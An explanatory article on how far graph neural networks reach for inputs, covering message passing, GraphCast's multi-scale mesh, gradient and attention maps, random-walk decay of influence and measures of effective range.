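# Gradient and attention maps of graph neural networks: what they show about reliance on distant inputs

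## How graph and mesh networks pass information between nodes

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph consists of nodes, which represent things, and edges, which represent relations between them. The nodes might be atoms in a molecule, with bonds as edges, or points on the globe in a weather model, where most edges join nearby points. The network predicts something at a node, such as the temperature there six hours from now, from numbers that describe that node and many others. To see how far away the inputs that matter to a prediction are, researchers often use a map that shades every node by a gradient or an attention weight. Both quantities depend on how the network passes information along edges.

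People ask which inputs these networks rely on because the networks now stand in for physical calculations. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained to reproduce a quantum-chemistry computation that takes about an hour for one small molecule. The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction runs a forecast model based on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's graph network, four times a day. Such a network can have a low average error and still rely on the wrong inputs, in which case there is little reason to trust it on a molecule or storm unlike those in its training data.

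### One layer of message passing

Each node $v$ has a feature vector $x_v$, a list of numbers that might encode the type of an atom or the temperature and wind at a point. Edges can have features too, such as the type of a bond. The hop distance between two nodes is the number of edges on the shortest path between them.

A message-passing network works in layers, and in each layer every node updates its state from its direct neighbours. The state of node $v$ before the first layer is simply its features, $h_v^0 = x_v$. Gilmer and colleagues split the layer into two steps:

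$$a_v^t = \sum_{w \in N(v)} M_t(h_w^t, h_v^t, e_{wv}), \qquad h_v^{t+1} = U_t(h_v^t, a_v^t)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $e_{wv}$ holds the features of the edge between $w$ and $v$. The function $M_t$ turns each neighbour's state into a message, $a_v^t$ is the sum of these messages, and $U_t$ combines that sum with the node's own state. Training sets the parameters of both functions, which all nodes in a layer share. Because the messages are summed, the order of the neighbours makes no difference. For a prediction about a whole molecule, another function combines the final states of all the nodes.

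In the graph convolutional network, a simple and widely used architecture, the message is the neighbour's state multiplied by a learned matrix and by a fixed number, $1/\sqrt{d_v d_w}$, where $d_v$ and $d_w$ are the numbers of edges at the two nodes. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) fits more than 200 architectures into one scheme that separates where information moves from what moves. In the graph convolutional network, the learned matrix determines what moves, while the fixed numbers determine how strongly it moves and where, and only the "where" part affects how far information can travel.

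### Which inputs can reach an output

Suppose a graph is a path of seven nodes, numbered 1 to 7 in order, and the network makes its prediction at node 1. After one layer, the state of node 1 depends on the input features $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the state of node 2 depends on $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. The second layer computes the new state of node 1 from these two states, so it also depends on $x_3$. Each further layer adds one node, so after $T$ layers the prediction depends only on $x_1$ to $x_{T+1}$. Node 7 is six hops away, so it can affect the prediction only if the network has at least six layers. In a three-layer network, changing the features of nodes 5, 6 and 7 has no effect on the prediction, whatever weights the network has learned.

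The support of an output is the set of input nodes that the architecture allows to affect it. Much of the literature calls this the receptive field. *Understanding and Tackling Over-Dilution in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) defines the receptive field of a node $v$ as all nodes within shortest-path distance $l$ of $v$, which for a plain message-passing network is the support after $l$ layers. *Reachability Is Not Enough* (Bianchi, 2026) proves a more general version that covers networks with several branches. The radius of the support depends on the largest number of steps across an edge on any route through the computation. Calculation within a node does not increase the radius, and neither do parallel branches unless one feeds into another. A deep network can therefore have a small support.

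The support contains every node that can affect the output, but a trained network's output may not depend on all of them. Signals from distant nodes also tend to arrive weakened, or compressed with many others into one fixed-size vector.

One way to enlarge the support without stacking more layers is to add a virtual node with an edge to every other node. In each layer, the virtual node receives the states of all the nodes, and every node receives the state that the virtual node had one layer earlier. On the seven-node path, $x_7$ reaches the virtual node in layer one and node 1 in layer two. Two layers are enough in a graph of any size because, as *Understanding Virtual Nodes* (Southern, Di Giovanni and colleagues, 2024) points out, no two nodes are then more than two hops apart. This method loses some detail. If the virtual node takes a plain average, for example, swapping the features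 of nodes 4 and 7 leaves the state of node 1 unchanged after two layers.

A coarser level of edges also shortens paths, but more selectively. If edges are added between nodes 1 and 4 and between nodes 4 and 7, $x_7$ again reaches node 1 in two layers, this time through node 4. Such additions make "distance" ambiguous, since node 7 is six hops from node 1 on the original path but two hops away on the enlarged graph. Anyone who plots a quantity against hop distance has to state which graph they used to count hops.

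### A weather model as an example

GraphCast relies on coarse edges. It is a mesh network, so its nodes are points of a physical mesh, which here covers the globe. The model, described by Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues in *GraphCast*, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. Feeding its predictions back in gives a ten-day forecast. The network has three parts, and its data lie on a latitude-longitude grid of 1,038,240 points, with 227 predicted variables at each.

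The encoder moves the data from the grid to a mesh of 40,962 nodes spread almost evenly over the sphere. It uses one message-passing step, along edges from each grid point to nearby mesh nodes. The processor then runs 16 message-passing layers on the mesh, each with its own parameters. Finally, the decoder sends messages to each grid point from the three corners of the mesh triangle that contains it, and the network adds the resulting change to the current weather.

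The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. Lam and colleagues split every triangle into four, six times over, and keep the edges of all seven meshes. The nodes of each coarse mesh are also nodes of the finer ones, so the long and short edges form a single graph with 327,660 directed edges.

Each node that a refinement adds sits at the midpoint of an edge of the previous mesh, one hop from a node of that mesh. Any node is therefore at most six hops from one of the original 12 corners. Any two corners are at most three hops apart, so a path between any two nodes needs at most fifteen hops. The processor has sixteen layers, so the support of every grid point's six-hour forecast is the whole globe. With the finest edges alone, two opposite corners of the icosahedron would be 192 hops apart, and sixteen layers would cover a twelfth of that distance.

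The *Change Log* of NOAA, the US weather agency that includes NCEP, dates the first operational version of the GraphCast-based model to December 2025. The difference between the inputs that can affect a forecast, which span the globe, and the inputs it really uses therefore now matters for a working forecast service.

### The attention layer

Lam and colleagues decided against letting every point exchange information directly with every other point because the memory required grows with the square of the number of points. A grid of about a million points has about a trillion pairs. Smaller graphs need a manageable amount of memory, so attention layers can be used to connect every pair of nodes directly.

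*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) gives the form that most models use. The layer computes three vectors from each node's state by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The score of node $j$ for node $i$ is the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key, divided by the square root of the vectors' length $d_k$. A function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

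$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Suppose node $i$ attends to three nodes with scores 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives attention weights of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the values are the single numbers 1, 4 and 10, the three nodes contribute about 0.67, 0.98 and 0.90 to an output of roughly 2.5. The node with the largest weight makes the smallest contribution because its value is small. Real layers usually run several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel and combine their outputs.

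The support depends on which nodes the sum runs over. In a graph attention network, $j$ ranges only over the neighbours of $i$, so each layer still reaches one hop, as in the convolutional case, but the weights depend on the current states and not just on the edge counts. In a graph transformer, $j$ can range over all nodes, so a single layer can extend the support to the whole graph. Such a layer does not use the edges, so designers have to supply the graph's structure in other ways. As Southern and colleagues describe, graph transformers rely heavily on extra features that encode each node's position in the graph, and some designs also run ordinary message passing alongside the global attention and add the two results.

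### Derivatives and the Jacobian

The derivative measures how strongly an input affects an output. It is the ratio of the change in the output to a small change in the input, as the change in the input shrinks towards zero. Take the function $y = 3x_1 + x_2^2$ at the point $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 2$. Raising $x_1$ by 0.01 raises $y$ by 0.03, so the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 3. Raising $x_2$ by 0.01 raises $y$ by 0.0401, a ratio of 4.01, which approaches the derivative of 4 as the change shrinks. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ varies with $x_2$, and it is zero at $x_2 = 0$ even though $y$ still depends on $x_2$.

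The Jacobian is the table of all such derivatives, with a row for each output number and a column for each input number. *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the best linear approximation of the network at the given input. In a graph network, it divides into blocks, one for each pair of nodes. The block $\partial h_u^T / \partial x_v$ holds the derivatives of every output at node $u$ with respect to every input feature of node $v$. GraphCast has 227 outputs and 474 input features at each grid point, so a single block has more than 100,000 entries. Researchers therefore reduce each block to one number, the overall size of its entries, which is the influence of $v$ on $u$.

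If $v$ lies outside the support of $u$, the block is zero for every input and every setting of the weights. Two architectures with the same support can still allow different Jacobians. Southern and colleagues prove that with an averaging virtual node, the derivative of a node's state with respect to another node's state two layers earlier is the same for all nodes more than two hops away. This is the swapped-features effect expressed in derivatives. In a graph transformer, the corresponding derivative can be different for every node.

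### Four questions that people run together

Claims that a network is "long-range" tend to conflate four different things. Suppose a network with six layers runs on the earlier path of seven nodes. The correct answer at node 1 is always the feature of node 7, but in the training data node 2 happens to have the same feature as node 7 nearly every time.

*Which inputs can affect the output?* All seven, and one can tell this from the architecture before any training takes place.

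Which inputs actually affect a node's output depends on what the network learned. Copying from node 2 takes one layer and is almost always right, so a trained network may respond strongly to node 2 and hardly at all to node 7. On artificial tasks with known answers, Bianchi found that models with similar reach used distant information very differently, and that a model could have a low average error but still fail on the part that depended on distant information.

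The task requires only the input at node 7, regardless of which network is used to solve it. One name for the required distance is the problem radius, which Bamberger and colleagues trace to earlier work by Alon and Yahav. It is the smallest number of hops that suffices to solve the task, which is six here. For real data the radius is generally unknown, and people estimate it by trying networks of different depths. The estimate is rough because deep message-passing networks are hard to train, and a network that gains nothing from extra layers may have failed to learn to use them.

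Knowing that the network responds to an input does not show how it uses that input. If it responds to node 7, for example, it might copy that node's feature, or it might use the feature only to check whether to copy from node 2. The route the signal takes can also stay hidden. In one of Bianchi's test tasks, a marked source sits on a ring of nodes, exactly opposite the node where the network must reproduce the source's label, so the signal can travel clockwise, anticlockwise or both ways. A map that shades the input nodes would highlight the source in all three cases.

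An input-gradient map is evidence of which inputs actually affect the output, but only for small changes around the given input. Even for such changes, summarizing the map by distance can mislead because it groups together all nodes that are equally far away. Bianchi notes that a network can match the distances a task requires while using the wrong nodes at those distances. Attention weights, unlike gradients, are part of the computation itself. Treating them as a measure of which inputs affect the output needs further justification, since the largest weight in the three-node example went with the smallest contribution.

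## Input-gradient maps and why influence fades with distance

Most input-gradient maps are bright around the output node and turn dark long before the edge of the support. In simple networks, one can derive this pattern from the graph alone.

### How to make a map

A researcher who wants a map of a trained network goes through six steps:

1. Choose an input graph and an output node $v$, and reduce the prediction at $v$ to a single number, the score $s_v$. In a weather model, the score could be the forecast temperature at one grid point.
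2. Run the network, then backpropagate from the score to the input features. Backpropagation applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the output back to the input. In training, it supplies the derivatives of an error with respect to the weights, which the training algorithm then adjusts. For a map, the weights stay frozen and the researcher reads off the derivatives with respect to the inputs.
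3. At each input node $u$, combine the derivatives for its features into one number, usually their Euclidean norm, $a_v(u) = \lVert \partial s_v / \partial x_u \rVert$. This is the influence of $u$.
4. Repeat for many inputs and average.
5. Divide each node's influence by the total, so that the shares sum to one.
6. Plot the shares, either as shades on the graph or as a distance profile, which adds up the shares of all nodes at the same hop distance from $v$.

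One backward pass gives the derivatives for all input nodes. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) start the backward pass with a gradient of 1 at one output pixel of an image network and 0 at all the others, so they need neither an error function nor a correct answer.

Suppose each node has two features, and the backward pass gives derivatives of (3, −4) at node A, (1, 0) at node B and (0, 0) at node C. The norms are 5, 1 and 0, so A has 83% of the influence, B has 17% and C has none.

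### Choices that change the picture

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. With two classes, the probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-f})$, where $f$ is the logit. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit multiplied by $p(1-p)$. That factor is 0.25 when the network is undecided, at $f=0$, and below 0.007 at $f=5$, where $p$ exceeds 99%. *BayesGrad* (Akita, Nakago and colleagues, 2018) uses the gradient of the logit because the gradient of the probability gave worse results.

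Within a single map, the factor is the same for all nodes and step 5 removes it. It distorts the results when a researcher averages or ranks raw influences across inputs, because the inputs on which the network is most certain then count for almost nothing. With more than two classes, each probability also depends on the competing logits, so even the shares can change. For classifiers, Bianchi uses the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the largest competing logit, so the map shows which inputs could change the decision.

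The map also depends on how each node's derivatives are combined into one score. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Baldassarre and Azizpour, 2019) squares the norm, which would raise A's share in the example from 83% to 96%. Because influence is usually largest near the output node, squaring makes a network look more local. Adding up the signed derivatives gives −1 at A and 1 at B, so the two nodes look equally important, although A's features have much larger effects that cancel in the sum. *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) defines influence in words as a sum of absolute values, but its printed formula adds signed entries.

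Signs do help show whether an input pushes the prediction up or down. To explain predictions of solubility in water, Akita and colleagues score each atom by multiplying its features, measured from a baseline, by the prediction's derivatives with respect to them and adding the products. In one molecule, this score was positive for an amine group, which helps the compound dissolve, and negative for benzene rings, which hinder it.

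Averaging is necessary because a map for one input can be erratic. Many networks pass each layer's output through the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its derivative is 1 or 0, so no gradient passes through a unit whose input is negative. In Luo and colleagues' random networks, the output unit was often zero, which made the whole map zero. They averaged over 20 runs in most tests and over 100 in one.

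Averaging node by node makes sense only if all inputs share one graph, as in a weather model. For molecules, whose graphs differ, one can average the distance profiles instead. The order of steps 4 and 5 also matters, because averaging first lets inputs with large gradients dominate, while normalising first gives every input the same weight.

One can also average maps over altered inputs or networks. SmoothGrad, a method from image analysis, adds random noise to the input and averages the resulting maps. Akita and colleagues object that an atom's type is discrete, so a noisy feature vector corresponds to no real atom. Their method, BayesGrad, keeps the input fixed and switches off random units of the network instead.

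To test the methods, they trained networks to detect pyridine, a ring of five carbon atoms and one nitrogen atom, so they knew which atoms a good map should highlight. They scored each map by how well its ranking separated ring atoms from the rest, with 1 as a perfect score. Over 30 networks, each trained on 1,000 compounds, the plain gradient scored 0.506 on average, SmoothGrad 0.514 and BayesGrad 0.544. Averaging over networks helped a little, but even the best maps ranked many other atoms above the ring atoms.

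The effective receptive field is the part of the support whose influence is not negligible, so measuring it requires a cut-off for "negligible". In their theory, Luo and colleagues take one standard deviation of the influence as the radius. In their experiments, they count every pixel whose influence exceeds 4.55% of the central pixel's. A bell curve falls to 4.55% of its peak about 2.5 standard deviations from its centre, so the second rule gives a radius about 2.5 times as large for the same network.

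### From images to graphs

Luo and colleagues studied convolutional networks, which compute each pixel of a layer from a small window of pixels in the layer below. Each added layer widens the support by the same amount. The influence within it is uneven because a central pixel can reach the output by many routes through the layers, and a pixel at the edge by very few. With equal weights in every window, the influence of a pixel is proportional to its number of routes. Over many layers, these numbers approach a bell curve with standard deviation

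$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

in each direction, for $n$ layers with windows $k$ pixels wide. Twenty layers with windows of width 3 give a support that extends 20 pixels from the centre and a standard deviation of only 3.7 pixels. The proof requires positive weights. For random weights of both signs, the same argument applies to the variance of the gradient.

Researchers first applied gradient maps to graphs to find out which nodes matter, as in the pyridine test. Baldassarre and Azizpour built an artificial problem where the answer is just as clear. In it, a sick person infects everyone they are linked to, except people who are immune or linked only virtually. For a healthy person about to fall ill, the squared gradient was largest at that person's own node rather than at the sick neighbour's. The derivative is correct, because someone slightly sicker at the start would have been sicker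 at the end, but few people would call the person's own initial state the cause of the infection.

The map also depends on how a node combines its incoming messages. A sum or an average passes the gradient on to all neighbours, while a maximum passes it only to the neighbour with the largest message, so the map can show no influence from a second sick neighbour.

Xu and colleagues used the same derivatives to study how far away the influential nodes are. They call the set of normalised influences on a node its influence distribution. In *Effective Receptive Field of Graph Neural Networks*, Nicolicioiu and Duta studied the same question but worked with images, as Luo and colleagues did, treating regions of an image as nodes of a graph.

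### Influence as a random walk

The argument is easiest to follow in a graph convolutional network without ReLU. If $A$ is the table of the fixed weights that come from the graph and $W_1, \dots, W_L$ are the learned matrices, Nicolicioiu and Duta show that the derivatives of the output at node $p$ with respect to the input at node $i$ are

$$\frac{\partial Y_p}{\partial X_i} = (A^L)_{p,i}\,(W_1 W_2 \cdots W_L)^{\top}$$

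The number $(A^L)_{p,i}$ is the sum, over all routes of $L$ steps from $p$ to $i$, of the product of the fixed weights along each route. The learned matrices appear only in the second factor, which is the same for every input node, so normalising removes that factor. The normalised map of such a network therefore depends only on the graph and the number of layers, and training cannot change it.

In the version that Xu and colleagues analyse, each node averages over its neighbours and itself, so a node with $d$ neighbours gives each of these states the weight $1/(d+1)$. A random walker who chooses uniformly among the current node and its neighbours at every step makes each choice with this same probability. The product of the weights along a route is therefore the probability that the walker takes that route, and $(A^L)_{p,i}$ is the probability that a walker starting at the output node $p$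 is at node $i$ after $L$ steps.

Xu and colleagues prove that the same holds on average with ReLU, under the strong assumption that every path through the network is equally likely to be active. A path is active when every ReLU unit on it has a positive input. The shared probability scales every node's expected influence equally, so it cancels when the influences are normalised. In a real network, whether a unit's input is positive depends on the features and the learned weights, and training may well make the network block some inputs and pass on others. The proof also averages signed derivatives, so it fits the printed formula better than the definition in words.

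Nicolicioiu and Duta make a similar assumption, that each unit is active half the time, independently from layer to layer. Each ReLU layer then halves every node's expected influence, so the nodes' relative influence stays the same. If they also average over random weights, positive and negative values cancel and the expected influence is zero. For the network without ReLU, they therefore use the variance. Its square root is again proportional to $(A^L)_{p,i}$.

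As evidence that the theory holds in practice, Xu and colleagues show maps of trained networks next to the matching random walks. The two look much alike, but these examples show only rough agreement.

Two common variations change the walk slightly. With the standard weights of $1/\sqrt{d_v d_w}$, an input node with four times as many edges as another has half as much influence, relative to that other node, as it would under the walk. Residual connections, which add a node's previous state to its new one, correspond to a lazy random walk, which often stays at the same node, so influence spreads more slowly.

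The random-walk result also allows influence to spread almost evenly across a graph instead of fading with distance. In an expander, which is a highly connected graph, a random walk reaches almost every node with nearly equal probability after a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size. After that many steps, influence is almost even across the graph, and a node's state depends little on which node it is. Xu and colleagues found both patterns in one social network. A walk from its dense core soon covered nearly the whole graph, while a walk from a tree-like fringe stayed among a few nodes until it reached the core after five steps.

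### Ten layers on a path

*Improving the Effective Receptive Field of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Finder, Shapira Weber and colleagues, 2025) works through the simplest graph on which influence does fade, an infinite path. The graph has no self-loops, so each layer replaces a node's state with the sum of its two neighbours' states. After one layer, node 0 holds $x_{-1} + x_1$. After two layers it holds $x_{-2} + 2x_0 + x_2$, where $x_0$ is counted twice because it returns through both neighbours. After three it holds $x_{-3} + 3x_{-1} + 3x_1 + x_3$.

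After $\ell$ layers, the coefficients form a row of Pascal's triangle and sum to $2^\ell$, so dividing by $2^\ell$ turns them into shares. (The paper prints the divisor as $2\ell$, a misprint.) For ten layers, the divisor is 1,024. The table gives the distance profile for this case and for one where each node averages over itself and its two neighbours.

| Hop distance | Routes to each node, no self-loops | Share of influence, no self-loops | Share of influence, with self-loops |
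|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 252 | 24.6% | 15.2% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 28.3% |
| 2 | 210 | 41.0% | 22.9% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 16.1% |
| 4 | 120 | 23.4% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 6 | 45 | 8.8% | 2.1% |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| 8 | 10 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.003% |

The zeros at odd distances come from the missing self-loops. Every step moves the walker to a neighbouring node, so after ten steps it is always an even number of hops from the start. With self-loops, the walker can also stay where it is, which fills in the zeros. These gaps can affect predictions as well as maps. Bianchi tested a 20-step averaging filter on copying a label along a path without self-loops, and the filter's accuracy peaked at even distances.

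Node 0 has more influence than any other single node, but the largest share lies at distance 2 because two nodes are there, with 20.5% each, and only one is at distance 0. A distance profile depends on both the number of nodes at each distance and the influence of each node. On graphs where the number of nodes grows quickly with distance, the profile can peak far from the output node even if the influence of each node falls steadily.

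With ten layers, nodes up to ten hops away can influence the output, but the two outermost nodes together have only 0.2% of the influence. Under the cut-off Luo and colleagues used in their experiments, a node counts only if it has more than 1.1%. The nodes at distance 8 have just under 1.0% each, so the effective receptive field has a radius of six hops. Taking one standard deviation as the radius instead gives about three hops.

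### Why spread grows with the square root of depth

On the path without self-loops, a walker at position $x$ moves to $x+1$ or $x-1$ with equal probability. The average of $(x+1)^2$ and $(x-1)^2$ is $x^2+1$, so each step adds 1 to the average squared distance from the start. After $T$ steps, the average squared distance is $T$ and the typical distance is $\sqrt{T}$. This is 3.2 hops for ten layers and 6.3 for forty, so doubling the spread takes four times as many layers. With self-loops, each step adds two thirds instead of 1, but the typical distance still grows with the square root of the number of layers.

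Finder and colleagues derive an upper bound on the influence of the outermost nodes. In terms of hop distance, all nodes at distance $r$ or more, on both sides together, have at most $2e^{-r^2/(2\ell)}$ of the influence after $\ell$ layers. Keeping this bound the same while doubling $r$ again requires quadrupling $\ell$. Because $r$ is squared, influence on the path decays even faster than exponentially, although they describe the decay as exponential.

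They also compare message passing with the spread of heat, where the number of layers corresponds to time. In their illustration, the effective receptive field grows from about 0.3 at time 1 to only about 0.6 at time 5.

Doubling the spacing of a grid has the same effect as making heat spread four times as fast, which suggests that coarser graphs could carry influence further. Finder and colleagues therefore run message passing on the graph and several coarser copies of it, exchanging information between them after each layer. They tested this on copying a label across $k$ hops with $k$ layers, so the source was always just within the support. On a chain attached to a tightly connected cluster, the ordinary network began to fail at about 7 hops, while a network with three coarser scales still had 100% accuracy at about 37 hops.

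Bianchi proves a more general version of the square-root rule for any process that repeatedly averages over neighbours with non-negative weights, as long as the graph is large enough that the walk has not yet spread over all of it. The distance grows with the number of updates $T$ as $T^{1/d_w}$, where $d_w$ is a property of the graph called the walk dimension. In the ordinary case $d_w$ is 2, which gives the square-root rule. When $d_w$ is larger, doubling the distance takes more than four times as many updates.

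The rule also applies to networks meant to use the whole graph. In restart diffusion, each update mixes the neighbours' averaged states, with weight $\beta$, and the original input, with weight $1-\beta$. If the updates run until the states stop changing, the typical walk length is about $1/(1-\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.99$ that is 100 steps, or a range on the order of 10 hops. A network that stops after 20 updates reaches only about $\sqrt{20}$, or 4.5 hops, even if its designer chose $\beta$ for the longer range.

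### How negative coefficients avoid the slowdown

A random walk spreads slowly because it keeps turning back, and with non-negative weights the contributions of these returning walks can only add up. Subtraction can remove them. Let $S$ stand for averaging over the two neighbours on the path. Applying it twice puts a quarter of the influence at each node two hops away and leaves half at the start. Doubling this result and subtracting the original input cancels the half that came back:

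$$2S^2x_0 - x_0 = \tfrac{1}{2}x_{-2} + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$$

Here $S^2x_0$ is the value at node 0 after two rounds of averaging. Each further update averages the latest result, doubles it and subtracts the result just before the latest one. After ten updates, all the influence comes from exactly ten hops away, compared with 0.2% under plain averaging.

This recipe produces the Chebyshev polynomials. A Chebyshev filter sums the results of each step using learned weights, so it can place influence at any distance up to its number of updates. Bianchi shows that such filters can approximate the end result of restart diffusion with a number of updates that grows almost in proportion to the range, rather than to its square.

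A graph convolutional network's learned matrices also contain negative numbers, but they multiply all routes alike, so they cannot cancel some routes while keeping others. Cancellation depends on whether routes of different lengths can get different signs. They can in a network that uses one learned matrix for a node's own state and another for its neighbours.

Training still has to find suitable coefficients. Bianchi compared a Chebyshev filter with one that weights the plain powers of $S$, both up to degree 20. The two can express the same functions. On the label-copying task, the Chebyshev filter was accurate up to 20 hops, while the plain-power filter lost accuracy beyond the distances in its training data. Since both had the same reach, Bianchi attributes the difference to how easily each form can be fitted.

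### How trained networks depart from the random walk

The decay on the path is therefore a result about uniform or averaging propagation, and it is exact only without ReLU or similar functions. In trained networks, influence can fade faster or slower. Luo and colleagues measured the effective receptive field of an image network that labels street scenes. Training widened the field from about 100 to almost 150 pixels across, but most of the 505-pixel support still had negligible influence.

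Bianchi measured the radius that contains 90% of the influence in graph networks trained on a task that needs inputs from the whole graph. All three networks could use inputs up to 20 hops away. The radius averaged 10.1 hops in a 20-layer network with learned gates on its edges, 13.8 in a Chebyshev network, and only 3.7 in a network that learns how many of its layers to use. For comparison, a 20-step random walk on a long path gives a radius of 8 hops.

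Reliance on distant inputs is not always desirable. In *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency*, Lan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional network to simulate how the internal structure of metals changes. The physical equations involve only neighbouring points, and they used an effective-receptive-field analysis to check that the network had learned this local dependence.

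Some architectures let influence spread differently from node to node. Xu and colleagues propose a network that keeps every layer's result and, for each feature of each node, picks the largest value. Under an assumption like the earlier one, its expected influence is a mixture of shorter and longer random walks, in proportions that depend on the node. In a six-layer version trained on a citation network, the influence on a node in a tree-like region stayed within its small community. A graph attention network corresponds to a random walk that favors certain directions.

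Nicolicioiu and Duta also analyse a simplified layer with no softmax and one number per node, in which every node attends to every other. The expected influence of one node on another is proportional to $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_p, X_i)$, where the covariance $\mathrm{Cov}$ measures how closely the two nodes' features vary together. A distant node with similar features can therefore have more influence than an adjacent node with unrelated ones. On the same scale, a node's influence on itself is $(n+2)$ times the variance of its feature, where $n$ is the number of nodes. In a graph of 100 nodes, this is 51 times the influence of another node whose feature is always identical. Even a layer that doesn't use distance can therefore produce a map with a single bright spot at the output node.

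## Measuring how far a trained network looks

A distance profile has a number for every hop distance, and comparing several networks on several datasets involves thousands of profiles. Researchers therefore average the profiles into one curve or reduce each to a single number, its range. They use three main summaries, which can rank the same two networks differently.

### Three summaries

Bamberger and colleagues take the mean distance. Let $I_u(v)$ be node $v$'s share of the total influence on the output at node $u$, and $d(u,v)$ the distance between the two nodes. Their normalised range is

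$$\hat\rho_u = \sum_v I_u(v)\, d(u,v)$$

The range of a graph is the average over its output nodes, and the range of a dataset is the average over its graphs.

Liang, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Long-Range Interactions in Graph Machine Learning*, keep the distances apart. They add up the influence of all nodes exactly $h$ hops from an output node $v$, which gives $T_h(v)$, and average over output nodes to get $\bar T_h$. A plot of $\bar T_h/\bar T_0$ against $h$ then shows how much influence comes from each distance, relative to a node's influence on its own output. They also compute a single number for $N$ output nodes:

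$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_v \frac{\sum_h h\,T_h(v)}{\sum_h T_h(v)}$$

$R$ is Bamberger and colleagues' normalised range, with distance counted in hops. $R$ weights every output node equally, while the curve averages raw influences, so output nodes with large gradients affect the curve more.

Bianchi uses a quantile, the smallest radius that contains at least a fraction $q$ of the influence:

$$R_q(v) = \min\Big\{\, r : \sum_{h \le r} p_v(h) \ge q \,\Big\}$$

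Here $p_v(h)$ is the share of influence that comes from distance $h$. The radius $R_{90}$ contains 90% of the influence. In a message-passing network, it cannot exceed the number of layers.

The three summaries also use slightly different measures of influence. Bamberger and colleagues and Liang and colleagues sum the absolute derivatives of all outputs at a node with respect to all input features, while Bianchi takes the Euclidean norm of the gradient of one score. For discrete features, such as atom type, Bianchi swaps the original value for another permitted one and uses the change in the score instead of a derivative.

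The ten-layer path without self-loops from the previous section shows how the numbers relate. Out of 1,024 routes, 252 end at the output node, 420 end two hops away, and so on, so the mean distance is

$$\frac{2\cdot 420 + 4\cdot 240 + 6\cdot 90 + 8\cdot 20 + 10\cdot 2}{1024} = \frac{2520}{1024} \approx 2.46$$

Nodes within four hops have 89.1% of the influence and nodes at five hops have none, so $R_{90}$ is 6. Adding self-loops lowers the mean only to 2.05 but lowers $R_{90}$ to 4. A quantile moves in whole hops and can jump when the profile barely changes. In Liang and colleagues' form, the influence is 1.67 times that of the output node at two hops and 0.008 times at ten hops.

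Networks with the same mean distance can distribute their influence differently. If one network has all its influence at three hops and another has half at the output node and half at six hops, both have a mean of 3, but $R_{90}$ is 3 for the first and 6 for the second. $R_{90}$ can also be the same for very different distributions. A network with 88% of its influence at the output node and 12% at six hops has the same $R_{90}$ as a network with all its influence at six hops, although their means are 0.72 and 6. The mean is also sensitive to small amounts of very distant influence. Moving 1% of the influence from the output node to nodes 100 hops away raises the mean by one hop but rarely changes $R_{90}$.

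The hop-wise curve avoids these problems, but its height depends on how much the network uses the output node's own features. If the network uses them little, $\bar T_0$ is small and the whole curve rises.

Because none of the summaries measures whether a long range is useful, Bianchi compares the network's profile with the one the task requires, where that is known. Bianchi counts a larger range as an improvement only if it brings the two profiles closer together.

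### Why a mean?

Bamberger and colleagues derive their measure from properties that they think any measure of range should have. They begin with linear maps and one number per node, so the output at node $u$ is $\sum_v L_{uv}x_v$, and the weight $L_{uv}$ is the strength of the interaction from $v$ to $u$. They require four properties:

- **Locality.** The range at $u$ depends only on interactions that $u$ receives.
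- **Unit interaction.** If the output at $u$ is a copy of the input at $v$, the range at $u$ is $d(u,v)$.
- **Additivity.** If two maps have no interacting pair of nodes in common, the range of their sum is the sum of their ranges.
- **Homogeneity.** Multiplying all weights by $\alpha$ multiplies the range by $|\alpha|$.

Only one formula satisfies all four. Any linear map is a sum of single interactions, each of which copies one node's input to one node's output and multiplies it by a weight. By additivity, the range is the sum of the ranges of these interactions. Locality removes those that end at other nodes, homogeneity turns each remaining weight into a factor $|L_{uv}|$, and the unit property gives the distance. The result is

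$$\rho_u(L) = \sum_v |L_{uv}|\, d(u,v)$$

On the seven-node path, suppose the output at node 1 is $0.6x_1 + 0.32x_2 - 0.08x_7$. Its range is $0.32\cdot 1 + 0.08\cdot 6 = 0.8$. Doubling all the weights doubles the range to 1.6, although the inputs are no further away. Adding more nearby interactions also increases the range, so a node that copies from ten direct neighbours has a range of 10.

The normalised range removes both effects by dividing by the total weight:

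$$\hat\rho_u(L) = \frac{\sum_v |L_{uv}|\, d(u,v)}{\sum_v |L_{uv}|}$$

To derive it, Bamberger and colleagues keep locality and the unit property and replace the other two with a rule about averages. If maps $L^1$ and $L^2$ share no interacting pair, the range of $\alpha L^1 + \beta L^2$ must be the average of their ranges, weighted by $|\alpha|$ and $|\beta|$.

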